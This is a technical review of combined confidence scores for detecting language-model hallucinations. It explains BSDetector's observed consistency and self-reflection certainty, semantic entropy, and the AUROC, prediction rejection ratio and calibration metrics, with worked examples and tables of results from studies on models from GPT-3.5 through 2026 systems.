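# Combined confidence scores for detecting language-model hallucinations, from BSDetector to learned ensembles

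## Model errors, confidence scores and how the scores are tested

A confidence score is a number given to a language model's answer, with higher numbers for answers more likely to be correct. A combined score is computed from two or more measurements. BSDetector, which Chen and Mueller published in 2023, is an early example. It is a weighted average of how well the model's answers agree with one another and how the model rates its own answer. Researchers build such scores because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so the wording rarely reveals an error.

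Newer models still make these errors. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), five models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the software packages they mentioned. The best model in a comparable 2024 study had a rate of 3.59%. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported in September 2026 that its model Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when neither has documents or search, and so gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Small models can do much worse. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audits a model that runs on users' own devices. The model made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about a property of something that does not exist. It also rarely refused answerable questions, declining only 0.7% of 150.

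Before release, developers check a model with test questions whose answers they know. Users' questions come without known answers, and Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, point out that many systems produce far too much text for people to check all of it. If the model works from a document, software can compare the answer with the document. Otherwise, the only evidence available is the model's own behaviour, and the scores discussed here use only that evidence.

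### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is false content that a model states as fact. Bouchard and Chauhan define it similarly, as "any content that is nonfactual". Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, also include answers that depart from the prompt or a supplied text, so a true sentence in a summary counts if it contradicts the document. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to limit the term to wrong answers given with confidence. They exclude "I don't know" because it warns the reader. They reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination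 from uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work.

Experiments usually use a simpler definition, in which the whole answer is either right or wrong and a wrong answer counts as a hallucination. Studies differ on how to treat "I don't know". Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of detection methods, drop such answers before scoring. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of earlier methods, counts them as hallucinations. That choice can make a detector look good even if it mostly picks out "I don't know", which can be recognized without a detector. Kim and colleagues tested seven uncertainty-based detectors, using some prompts that invited the model to admit ignorance. On average, the detectors gave expressions of uncertainty a hallucination score of 0.57, against 0.42 for confident errors, though the seven varied a great deal.

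A person or program must then mark each answer as correct or incorrect. The simplest method is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to one on a list of accepted answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a valid answer may be missing from the list. A looser method measures overlap in wording. ROUGE-L, first made for judging summaries, is based on the longest sequence of words that the answer and the accepted answer share in the same order. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) calls an answer correct if its ROUGE-L is at least 0.5 and a hallucination otherwise. *The Illusion of Progress* uses a threshold of 0.3 when it tests the measure, following earlier work. A third method is to give a second language model the question, the accepted answer and the answer being marked, and ask it whether that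 answer is correct. *DRIFT* (2026) does this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the grounds that string matching is unreliable.

*The Illusion of Progress* checked two of these graders against three people, who annotated 200 answers from the model Mistral 7B. The language-model judge and ROUGE each caught 95.7% of the answers that the annotators thought wrong. When a grader marked an answer as wrong, the annotators agreed 74% of the time for the judge but only 40% for ROUGE. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary answers. Most results in this field rely on a language-model judge, which is still a noisy grader.

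### Signals and the access they need

A signal is one measurement taken from the model that carries some information about whether an answer is right. Three families matter for combined scores:

- Agreement among samples: put the same question to the model several times and see whether the new answers match the first.
- Self-assessment: ask the model whether its answer is correct, or how sure it is.
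- Token probability: read off the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens (words or pieces of words) as it wrote them.

The first two are black-box signals, which need only the model's text, so anyone who can send a prompt can compute them. Token probabilities are white-box signals because they come from inside the generation process. Bouchard and Chauhan note that many commercial services do not supply them. Where they are available, they take almost no extra computation, since the model has already calculated them.

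Terminology varies between papers. Kang et al. and Li et al. call token-probability methods "gray-box" and use "white-box" only for methods that read a model's internal activations. These white-box methods are a fourth family, and only people who run the model themselves can use them.

### AUROC: does the score put right answers above wrong ones?

The most common test is AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Take five answers. Three are correct, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two are wrong, with scores of 0.8 and 0.3. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives six pairs:

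- 0.9 is above both 0.8 and 0.3, so both pairs are in the right order.
- 0.7 is above 0.3 but below 0.8, so one of two is.
- 0.6 is also above 0.3 and below 0.8, so again one of two.

Four of the six pairs are in the right order and AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. A tie would count as half. (The initials stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Slide a threshold down from the highest score, plot the share of correct answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it, and the area under the resulting curve is the same 0.67.)

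AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all five by ten does not change it. Signals on very different scales can therefore be compared without any conversion. AUROC also does not depend on the proportion of wrong answers. With a second copy of each wrong answer, eight of twelve pairs are in order, and AUROC is still 0.67. So an AUROC of 0.8 alone is not enough to work out how many errors will remain among the answers that a system lets through.

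Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Black-box detectors averaged between 0.61 and 0.68, depending on the model, and detectors with more access to the model were not reliably better. On Llama 3.2 3B, the averages were 0.661 for black-box methods, 0.665 for methods that use token probabilities and 0.659 for methods that read internal activations, although the best single method in the last group reached 0.755. A typical detector in this benchmark therefore orders about two pairs in three correctly, as in the toy example. These models are small, and the figures may not carry over to the largest ones.

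AUROC is also only as reliable as the grades used to compute it. *The Illusion of Progress* scored the same detectors twice, once with ROUGE as grader and once with the language-model judge. On Mistral's answers to a set of real Google queries, perplexity (a measure built from token probabilities) had an AUROC of 0.852 under ROUGE and 0.584 under the judge. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729, and rose from fourth place among six methods to first. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, perplexity's average AUROC was slightly higher under the judge, at 0.725 compared with 0.715 under ROUGE. The two graders can give different results partly because ROUGE is sensitive to answer length, so a signal that mostly tracks length can appear to detect errors. Small differences between methods are therefore unreliable in papers that graded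 by word overlap.

### The prediction rejection ratio: what does discarding answers buy?

Systems that use a confidence score usually set a threshold and block answers below it or send them to a person. A natural test is to measure the accuracy of the remaining answers. Bouchard and Chauhan did this with Gemini 1.0 Pro, a model now several generations old. On one set of open questions, the model was right 28% of the time overall, and 63% of the time when their best black-box signal scored its answer at 0.6 or above. The 63% figure doesn't show how many answers the threshold removed, and a strict enough threshold can make almost any score look good by leaving only a handful of answers.

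The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) takes in the whole range of thresholds. Discard the least confident answer, then the next, and record the quality of the rest at each step. Do the same for a perfect ordering, which discards all the wrong answers first, and for random rejection, which on average leaves quality where it was. PRR is the score's gain over random rejection as a fraction of the perfect ordering's gain:

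$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

where each AUC is the area under a curve of quality against the share of answers rejected. For the same five answers:

| Answers rejected | Accuracy of the rest, using the score | Using a perfect ordering | Using random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
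| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Adding up the rows approximates the areas well enough here. The score's gains over random rejection sum to 0.52 and the perfect ordering's to 1.35, which makes PRR about 0.38. After three rejections the score does worse than chance, because the wrong answer at 0.8 is one of the two left. The last row, where only one answer is left, accounts for 0.40 of the 0.52. *CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) stops the calculation once half the answers are gone, so that extreme rejection cannot inflate the result. Stopping after two rejections barely changes PRR here, to 0.39, but the two versions can differ on real data, so it is unwise to compare PRR figures across papers without checking which version they used.

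A PRR of 0 means the score is no better than random rejection, and 1 means perfect rejection. Values can fall slightly below zero, as with the −0.024 that Kang and colleagues report for one method on school mathematics problems. Another advantage of PRR is that it works with graded quality as well as right-or-wrong answers. Vashurin and colleagues use it for translation and summarisation too, with automatic quality ratings.

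AUROC and PRR usually rank confidence scores in the same order, but not always. In Kang and colleagues' tests on trivia questions with Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, a method that rephrases the question and compares the answers had the higher AUROC (0.780 against 0.763), while a method based on weighted token probabilities had the higher PRR (0.635 against 0.590).

### Calibration: does 0.9 mean nine times in ten?

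Neither test asks whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean. A score is well calibrated if, among answers with a score near 0.9, about 90% are correct, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into bins by score, take the gap between average score and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

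$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average score}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ the number in total. Zero is perfect.

A score can rank answers perfectly and still fail this test. Suppose two correct answers score 0.99 and 0.98, and two wrong ones score 0.97 and 0.96. Every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, so AUROC and PRR are both 1. But all four fall in the top bin, where the average score is 0.975 and only half the answers are right, so ECE is 0.475. Anyone who read 0.96 as "almost certainly true" would be badly misled. A score can also match accuracy on average but be useless for finding errors. If each of the earlier five answers gets a score of 0.6, which is exactly the share that are correct, ECE is zero but AUROC is 0.5.

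The on-device model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* was badly calibrated. Its confidence on factual questions stayed near 100% almost regardless of how often it was right, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was the highest among comparable small models.

ECE needs plenty of data because its value depends on the choice of bins. With the original five scores and two bins split at 0.5, the upper bin's average score and accuracy are both 0.75, and ECE is 0.06. With ten bins, the same scores give an ECE of 0.38 because each answer is in its own bin.

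Which test matters depends on how the score will be used. If it is used to pick the most doubtful tenth of answers for a person to check, only the order of the scores matters. The score has to be calibrated if it is shown to a user as "90% likely to be correct", or if a threshold is set according to an allowed error rate. Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor ranking, because rescaling the scores without changing their order can lower ECE and doesn't affect AUROC. Kang and colleagues call this rescaling "calibration". The versions that match scores to actual accuracy need a set of graded answers to learn from.

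## Consistency: sampling more answers and comparing them

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. The answers tend to vary more when the model is guessing than when it has learned the fact well, so agreement among samples can help find errors.

BSDetector's measure, observed consistency, grew out of self-consistency, a 2022 technique for raising accuracy. Self-consistency samples several solutions to a problem and returns the most common final answer. It suits answers that are numbers or option letters, which a program can count. Observed consistency instead scores one answer, called the reference answer. It compares answers by meaning, so it also works on answers written in sentences.

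### Computing observed consistency

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, Chen and Mueller (2023) first generate the reference answer at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and at 0 the model always chooses the most probable one. The user sees this answer, and the later steps don't change it.

Chen and Mueller then ask the question k = 5 more times at temperature 1, the highest value OpenAI's interface allowed. Agreement between the answers means little unless the model could have answered differently. A higher temperature makes the answers vary more, but too high a temperature produces nonsense, so they also change the prompt for these five samples to ask for a step-by-step explanation before the answer (a chain of thought). They tried adding made-up context and giving the model a persona,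 but chain of thought worked best.

Next, an NLI model compares each sample with the reference answer. It gives three probabilities, for entailment, contradiction and neutrality, and the method keeps only the one for contradiction. In the paper's conference version, Chen and Mueller (2024) explain that the order of the two texts can bias the NLI model, so they run it both ways round and average:

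$$s_i = 1 - \frac{p_{\text{contra}}(y_i, y) + p_{\text{contra}}(y, y_i)}{2}$$

Here $y$ is the reference answer and $y_i$ is the $i$-th sample. The score $s_i$ depends on contradiction rather than general similarity, because two answers can differ in wording or detail without the model being unsure. Neutral pairs therefore count as agreement. If the reference answer names a city and a sample contains only a remark that the question is hard, neither contradicts the other, so $s_i$ can stay high.

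The NLI model is far smaller than the language model, so this step costs little. But it learned from a limited set of sentence pairs and can misjudge one-word answers. Chen and Mueller therefore add a cruder check, $r_i$, which is 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. They combine the two with a fixed weight and average over the samples:

$$o_i = 0.8\,s_i + 0.2\,r_i, \qquad O = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} o_i$$

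BSDetector's weight of 0.8 reflects the level of trust in the NLI model. It also limits the score to 0.8 for answers that don't match word for word, and long answers almost never do. This does no harm when all the answers are long, but it puts long answers at a disadvantage when they are mixed with short ones.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the reference answer is Canberra. The NLI model reads each answer as a full sentence, while the exact-match check looks only at the name. With invented scores:

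| Sample | s | r | o = 0.8s + 0.2r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.95 | 1 | 0.960 |
| Canberra | 0.90 | 1 | 0.920 |
| Canberra, ACT | 0.92 | 0 | 0.736 |
| Sydney | 0.10 | 0 | 0.080 |
| Melbourne | 0.15 | 0 | 0.120 |

The average is O = 0.563. The third sample agrees with the reference answer and loses 0.2 purely because of its wording.

### Which parts mattered in 2023

Chen and Mueller tested the design on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a long-outdated model, by changing one part at a time. They measured the AUROC of the full BSDetector score, which also includes the model's self-assessment. GSM8K and SVAMP contain school math problems, CSQA contains multiple-choice common-sense questions, and TriviaQA contains open-ended trivia questions.

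| Version | GSM8K | SVAMP | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSDetector, 5 samples | 0.951 | 0.927 | 0.769 | 0.817 |
| 10 samples | 0.961 | 0.937 | 0.802 | 0.814 |
| No chain of thought | 0.837 | 0.882 | 0.665 | 0.792 |
| NLI without exact match | 0.892 | 0.901 | 0.727 | 0.794 |
| Word overlap instead | 0.896 | 0.917 | 0.857 | 0.650 |
| Embeddings instead | 0.866 | 0.888 | 0.849 | 0.642 |

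Doubling the samples from five to ten gained 0.033 on CSQA and 0.010 on each mathematics dataset. Chen and Mueller write that ten samples did better on every dataset, but their table shows a slight fall on TriviaQA. They kept five samples because the gain did not justify twice as many calls.

Chain of thought raised AUROC substantially, especially on GSM8K, where it was 0.951 with chain of thought and 0.837 without. The paper attributes this to the greater variety of the samples. Another possible reason is that the samples on GSM8K were more accurate than the answers being checked. Only the samples used a chain-of-thought prompt, which raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on that dataset from 47% to 71%. Accuracy can't explain the whole effect, since on CSQA chain of thought raised it only from 72% to 74%, and AUROC still rose from 0.665 to 0.769.

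Adding the exact-match term improved on NLI alone by 0.023 to 0.059. But on CSQA, plain word overlap (the number of words two answers share, divided by the number in either) scored 0.857, compared with 0.769 for BSDetector's own measure. Embeddings also beat BSDetector's measure there. The CSQA results do not support Chen and Mueller's claim that their measure is essential, though they fit the paper's warning about NLI models and very short answers. On TriviaQA, BSDetector's measure did better, scoring 0.817 to word overlap's 0.650. The best comparison depends on the form of the answers, so a fixed weight of 0.8 on NLI is a compromise.

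The BSDetector paper reports no AUROC for observed consistency alone. The closest result is from a baseline that compares samples by NLI but lacks BSDetector's chain of thought, exact-match term and self-assessment. This baseline scored between 0.583 and 0.689 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so those three components account for much of BSDetector's lead.

### Other measures of agreement

Bouchard and Chauhan describe several alternative scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of them are the separate components of observed consistency: the exact-match rate, which is the average of $r_i$, and the non-contradiction probability, which is the average of $s_i$. In the Canberra example they are 0.4 and 0.604, and their weighted sum, 0.8 × 0.604 + 0.2 × 0.4, is the observed consistency of 0.563.

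Embedding similarity uses a different kind of comparison. A small model turns each answer into a vector $V$, a list of numbers placed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The score is the average cosine of the angle between the reference answer's vector and each sample's, rescaled from the range −1 to 1:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{V(y)\cdot V(y_i)}{\lVert V(y)\rVert\,\lVert V(y_i)\rVert}\right)$$

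Comparing the answers' embedding vectors avoids running an NLI model on every pair. But "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" are about the same thing and use nearly the same words, so their vectors can be close even though the answers contradict each other.

Semantic entropy is the best-known of these measures. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues extended it to hallucination detection in *Nature* in 2024, as *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) recounts. It first sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which for Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, means that the NLI model gives entailment a probability above 0.5 in both directions. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, then

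$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and highest when no two do. The original version weighted answers by their token probabilities, which made it a white-box signal. The discrete version counts answers instead, so it needs only their text. Bouchard and Chauhan turn it into a confidence score by including the reference answer in the count and computing $1 - H/\log(k+1)$.

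The Canberra example has six answers including the reference: four for Canberra, one for Sydney and one for Melbourne. The shares are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, H is 0.868 (with natural logarithms) and the confidence score is 0.516. If both non-Canberra samples had been Sydney, the score would rise to 0.645 because the answers would be less scattered. Observed consistency would stay the same if the NLI model rated Sydney as contradictory as Melbourne, because observed consistency doesn't compare the samples with one another.

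A more important difference is that observed consistency depends on which answer is the reference, while semantic entropy describes the whole set. If Sydney becomes the reference answer and Canberra one of the samples, the semantic entropy of the same six answers does not change. Observed consistency falls to 0.08 if all five samples have s = 0.10 and none matches. This is an advantage for scoring a particular answer, since entropy gives the same score to the majority answer and to the odd one out.

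*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives a real example. Qwen 0.5B, a very small model, answered D to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B, and its token probabilities indicated complete certainty. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. The answer shares are therefore 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy, this time with logarithms to base 2, is 1.922 bits. This exceeded the system's threshold of 1.343, so the system sent the question to a larger model, which answered correctly.

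Entropy estimated from few samples is too low on average. If a model has ten equally likely answers to a question, the true entropy is log 10, or 2.30, but five samples can show at most five different answers, so the estimate can't exceed log 5, or 1.61. According to *SENECA* (2026), researchers typically use only ten or so samples. The error is largest for questions on which the model has many possible answers, so it can affect the ranking of the scores as well as their size. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes a correction and finds that estimating the number of distinct meanings can identify wrong answers better than entropy.

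It is not clear which measure is best in practice. Bouchard and Chauhan compared them on six benchmarks, with 15 samples per question. With Gemini 1.0 Pro, an old model, the best black-box signal on every benchmark was either non-contradiction probability or semantic entropy, judged by F1 (a measure of how well a threshold separates right answers from wrong). The order of the other signals varied between benchmarks. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) found almost no difference on newer models between semantic entropy and the entropy of plain extracted answers. They were almost bound to find this, because their version of semantic entropy also grouped answers by exact match after tidying up the format. An NLI model would add little anyway when the answers are numbers or option letters.

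### Agreement in models from 2025 and 2026

Arana and colleagues provide the simplest evidence of how useful agreement is. They gave 130 prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, sampled five answers per prompt from each model, and graded the majority answer. The prompts were mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and instructions that required a strict format, such as a list in a particular data format.

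| Five samples | Cases | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| Any disagreement | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

Any disagreement among the samples was a strong sign of an error, but the samples were unanimous for 40 of the 101 errors, so no agreement measure could have caught those. AUROC ranged from 0.643 for GPT-4o to 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By task, it was 0.963 on the format instructions but only 0.680 on mathematics and 0.656 on multiple choice, so an average over the three would overstate how well the signal detects factual errors.

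Agreement does better on short factual questions. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) reports these results for self-consistency on SimpleQA, a set of such questions:

| Model | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.838 | 0.202 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.872 | 0.308 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.762 | 0.239 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.850 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.897 | 0.233 |

Agreement ranks answers well, but the ECE values are high, so 80% agreement does not mean an 80% chance of being right. In both model families, the larger model has the lower AUROC.

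Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested the GPT-4.1 family on harder questions. Fifty-three members of a graduate computer science class drew 50 samples per question, 265,000 in all, on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options) and AIME (competition mathematics with whole-number answers). Ding measured the rank correlation between agreement among the samples and whether the majority answer was right, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was positive in all twelve comparisons but modest, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59.

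GPT-4.1 did worst. In 77% of its GPQA results, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate on the same questions (52% against 48%), though its samples agreed less (82% on average, against 89%). Ding suggests that training on human feedback may concentrate a model's probability on one answer, but did not test this. The class had not recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions using known versions. The two models were equally accurate and GPT-4.1's samples again agreed more, but the difference in correlation was too small to be significant.

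The number of possible answers may also matter. Two random guesses match a quarter of the time on GPQA, which has four options per question, but almost never on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers. Agreement should therefore be stronger evidence of a correct answer on AIME, and in Ding's data the correlation was higher there than on GPQA for every model and prompt tested.

Ding's data are also relevant to BSDetector's chain-of-thought step. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason first raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.38 on GPQA, a borderline result, and from 0.55 to 0.58 on AIME, which could be chance. These gains are much less impressive than those in the 2023 ablation, but the two tests aren't equivalent. In Ding's, the answer being scored also came from the chain-of-thought prompt, so the model was equally capable when it produced the answer and the samples used to check it.

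Very accurate models usually give the same answer each time they are sampled, which limits what comparing samples can reveal. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave five identical answers to between 92% and 94% of 1,037 practice questions from the US law school admission test. The paper concludes that the errors of such models are "deterministic and resistant to sampling-based correction", but its figures for GPT-5 show that a majority vote corrected 18 of about 28 wrong first answers. The samples disagreed on about 75 questions. At least 24% of the first answers to those questions were wrong, compared with at most about 1% of the first answers to the rest. Disagreement is therefore useful for choosing which answers to check, even though voting adds less than two percentage points to accuracy.

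Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before every answer, are a harder case. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open-weight models on 17 tasks. These are the average AUROCs of agreement alone:

| Subject | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
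| Other science and technical subjects | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Humanities | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |

Part of the early gain arises because two samples can only agree or disagree, so the score has just two possible values and most pairs of answers tie. Going from five to eight samples still added a useful two or three points, but every extra sample from a reasoning model requires another long chain of thought. Del and colleagues also compared long and short reasoning in one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, using the same total number of tokens. Agreement was a markedly weaker confidence signal with long reasoning. One plausible explanation, which they raise before their experiments, is that during a long chain of thought the model already tries and discards alternatives that would otherwise appear as disagreement between samples.

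### Agreement and question difficulty

A model's sampled answers vary more on hard questions, and the model also gets more of those questions wrong. A signal could therefore earn a good AUROC by tracking difficulty, without measuring anything about the particular answer. Pishehvar and colleagues tested for this on a set of artificial arithmetic problems. Semantic entropy scored well at detecting a small model's errors, but a rule that used only the number of digits and operations in the question scored just as well without using a model.

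The result held on GSM8K, where semantic entropy from the small model's samples had an AUROC of 0.871. It clearly beat a difficulty score based on the number of steps in the worked solution, which a real system would not have. Few studies of agreement include such a check, so some of the AUROCs above may partly reflect question difficulty.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) shows how weak the relation between agreement and correctness can be when questions of very different difficulty are mixed. Cherif tested four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 50 questions from each of three datasets, for a total of 600 answers. The consistency score, which compared individual claims across five samples, had an AUROC of 0.638 over all the answers. Cherif then divided the answers into eight groups of 75 by level of agreement. The error rate was 73% in the group with the least agreement and 36% in the group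 with the most, but it rose and fell across the groups in between, so a somewhat higher score did not guarantee a lower risk of error.

Cherif gives two likely reasons. First, most of the scores lay close together, so small differences between them meant little. Second, errors depended far more on the dataset than on agreement. The models got 93% of answers wrong on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and 2.5% wrong on a set of school science questions. A threshold chosen on one would be useless on the other. Calibration was also poor, with an ECE of 0.372. The study is small, though, and its highest AUROC for consistency, 0.932 on the science questions, rests on five wrong answers.

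Semantic entropy did even worse in Cherif's test. It should be higher for wrong answers, but it was slightly higher for correct ones, apparently because these small models phrased correct answers in many different ways and gave the same popular misconception when they were wrong. Cherif reversed the score after seeing this, but AUROC was still only 0.527. Without a set of graded answers, someone using the standard formula on these models would not have known to reverse the score.

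## Self-assessment: asking the model whether its answer is right

Agreement measures miss errors that a model repeats in every sample. To catch these, Chen and Mueller added a second signal to BSDetector, self-reflection certainty, which is obtained by showing the model its own answer and asking whether it is right. This can help only if the model sometimes detects errors that it could not avoid making. Chen and Mueller expected this because the check gives the model another chance to reason about the question.

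### BSDetector's two questions

Self-reflection certainty, S, comes from two follow-up prompts. The first gives the model the original question and the proposed answer, and offers three options: the answer is correct, it is incorrect, or "I am not sure". The second repeats both, asks "Are you really sure the proposed answer is correct?" and tells the model to choose again. Both prompts require the model to write an analysis before choosing.

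"Correct" counts as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0, and S is the average of the two. In the Canberra example, suppose the model first chooses "correct" and then, when pressed, "not sure":

$$S = \frac{1 + 0.5}{2} = 0.75$$

The doubt is misplaced, since Canberra is the capital. The wording of the second question may itself provoke some doubt of this kind.

Two questions with three options each allow only five values of S: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Many answers therefore tie, which limits AUROC. Suppose a model chooses "correct" twice for 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and "incorrect" twice for all the others. The right answer scores higher in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of right-wrong pairs, and the two tie in another 58%. With ties counted as half, AUROC is 0.36 + 0.29 = 0.65.

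Chen and Mueller rejected a scale from 0 to 100, which might avoid the ties, because models that rated themselves on such a scale nearly always gave scores above 90. An overconfident model can still choose "correct" both times with their three options, but the options do let it indicate doubt explicitly.

### Three alternatives

The simplest alternative, which Chen and Mueller rejected, is a stated confidence, where the model writes a number and software reads it from the text. Some studies ask for the number along with the answer, and others use a separate prompt. Li and colleagues use a separate prompt that tells the model to reply with only a number between 0.0 and 1.0. If their software cannot find a number, it records 0.5.

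P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the probability that a model assigns to "True" when prompted to label an answer true or false. The model would usually write "True" whether that probability was 0.62 or 0.99, but P(True) distinguishes the two cases, so it produces far fewer ties than a choice between options. Its drawback is that it is a white-box signal, which requires access to the model's token probabilities.

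The third alternative is to give the question and answer to a different model. Bouchard and Chauhan call that model an external judge, and use "self-judge" for a model that grades its own answer. A second model may not make the same errors as the first, but it may also be less accurate on the subject. In cross-examination, a more elaborate version, the second model generates questions for the first over several turns and checks the answers for contradictions.

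### Results on models from before 2025

The BSDetector paper reports AUROC for self-reflection certainty used alone on two OpenAI models, both long outdated. In this table, "simple agreement" is the baseline that compares samples using NLI, without BSDetector's refinements.

| Dataset | Self-reflection, Text-Davinci-003 | Self-reflection, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Simple agreement, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
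| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.521 | 0.831 | 0.660 |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | 0.619 | 0.839 | 0.671 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.583 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.653 | 0.655 | 0.689 |

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, self-reflection was much better than simple agreement at mathematics and somewhat worse on the other two datasets. It was close to guessing on CSQA. Self-reflection also worked far better on mathematics with the newer of the two models than with the older one, but no better on trivia.

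The written analysis probably explains much of this pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave its reference answers without a chain of thought, so the follow-up prompts were the first to let it work through the problem step by step. Doing so helps much more with arithmetic than with trivia, because a model that does not know a fact usually cannot work it out by writing more.

Bouchard and Chauhan based their judges' prompt on BSDetector's first question, but they told the model to return only one of the three verdicts and not to answer the original question again. On SVAMP, with answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, the better of the two judges had an AUROC of only 0.51, compared with 0.88 for semantic entropy, the best agreement measure.

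The best judge trailed the best agreement measure by more on arithmetic than on other questions, which supports the idea that the missing analysis was partly to blame. The gap in F1 was 0.24 on GSM8K and 0.29 on SVAMP, the two arithmetic benchmarks, and between 0.06 and 0.11 on the other four. Bouchard and Chauhan found a similar pattern on a version of GPT-3.5, the model family for which BSDetector's questions had scored 0.839 on SVAMP. The two studies differ in other ways, including the number of follow-up questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the analysis. Bouchard and Chauhan say that newer models or other prompts might make better judges.

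Neither judge was consistently better than the other. Bouchard and Chauhan's learned ensemble can use both among its signals.

Kang and colleagues compared stated confidence with P(True) on two models from 2024, using 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and GSM8K. The figures are AUROCs:

| Signal | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, mathematics | GPT-4o-mini, trivia | GPT-4o-mini, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
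| Stated confidence | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.836 | 0.652 |
| P(True) | 0.727 | 0.654 | 0.772 | 0.833 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.813 | 0.735 |

For both models, stated confidence did better than P(True) on trivia but worse on mathematics. With GPT-4o-mini, the better of the two beat semantic entropy on each dataset, although semantic entropy needs several samples. With Llama 3 8B, neither did. Cross-examination scored below P(True) in all four comparisons despite its extra turns.

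### Small models since 2025

Self-assessment has become a stronger signal in models that reason at length before they answer, but stated confidence is still a weak signal in small models that don't.

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that such models put nearly all their answers at the top of a numerical confidence scale. With scores this uniform, a threshold is of little use. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and any ranking came from the 3% to 13% of answers that the models rated lower. The models did seem to register difficulty, since their average confidence on a question correlated with how hard it was (0.50, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but most of that information was lost when they had to express it as a number with minimal prompting.

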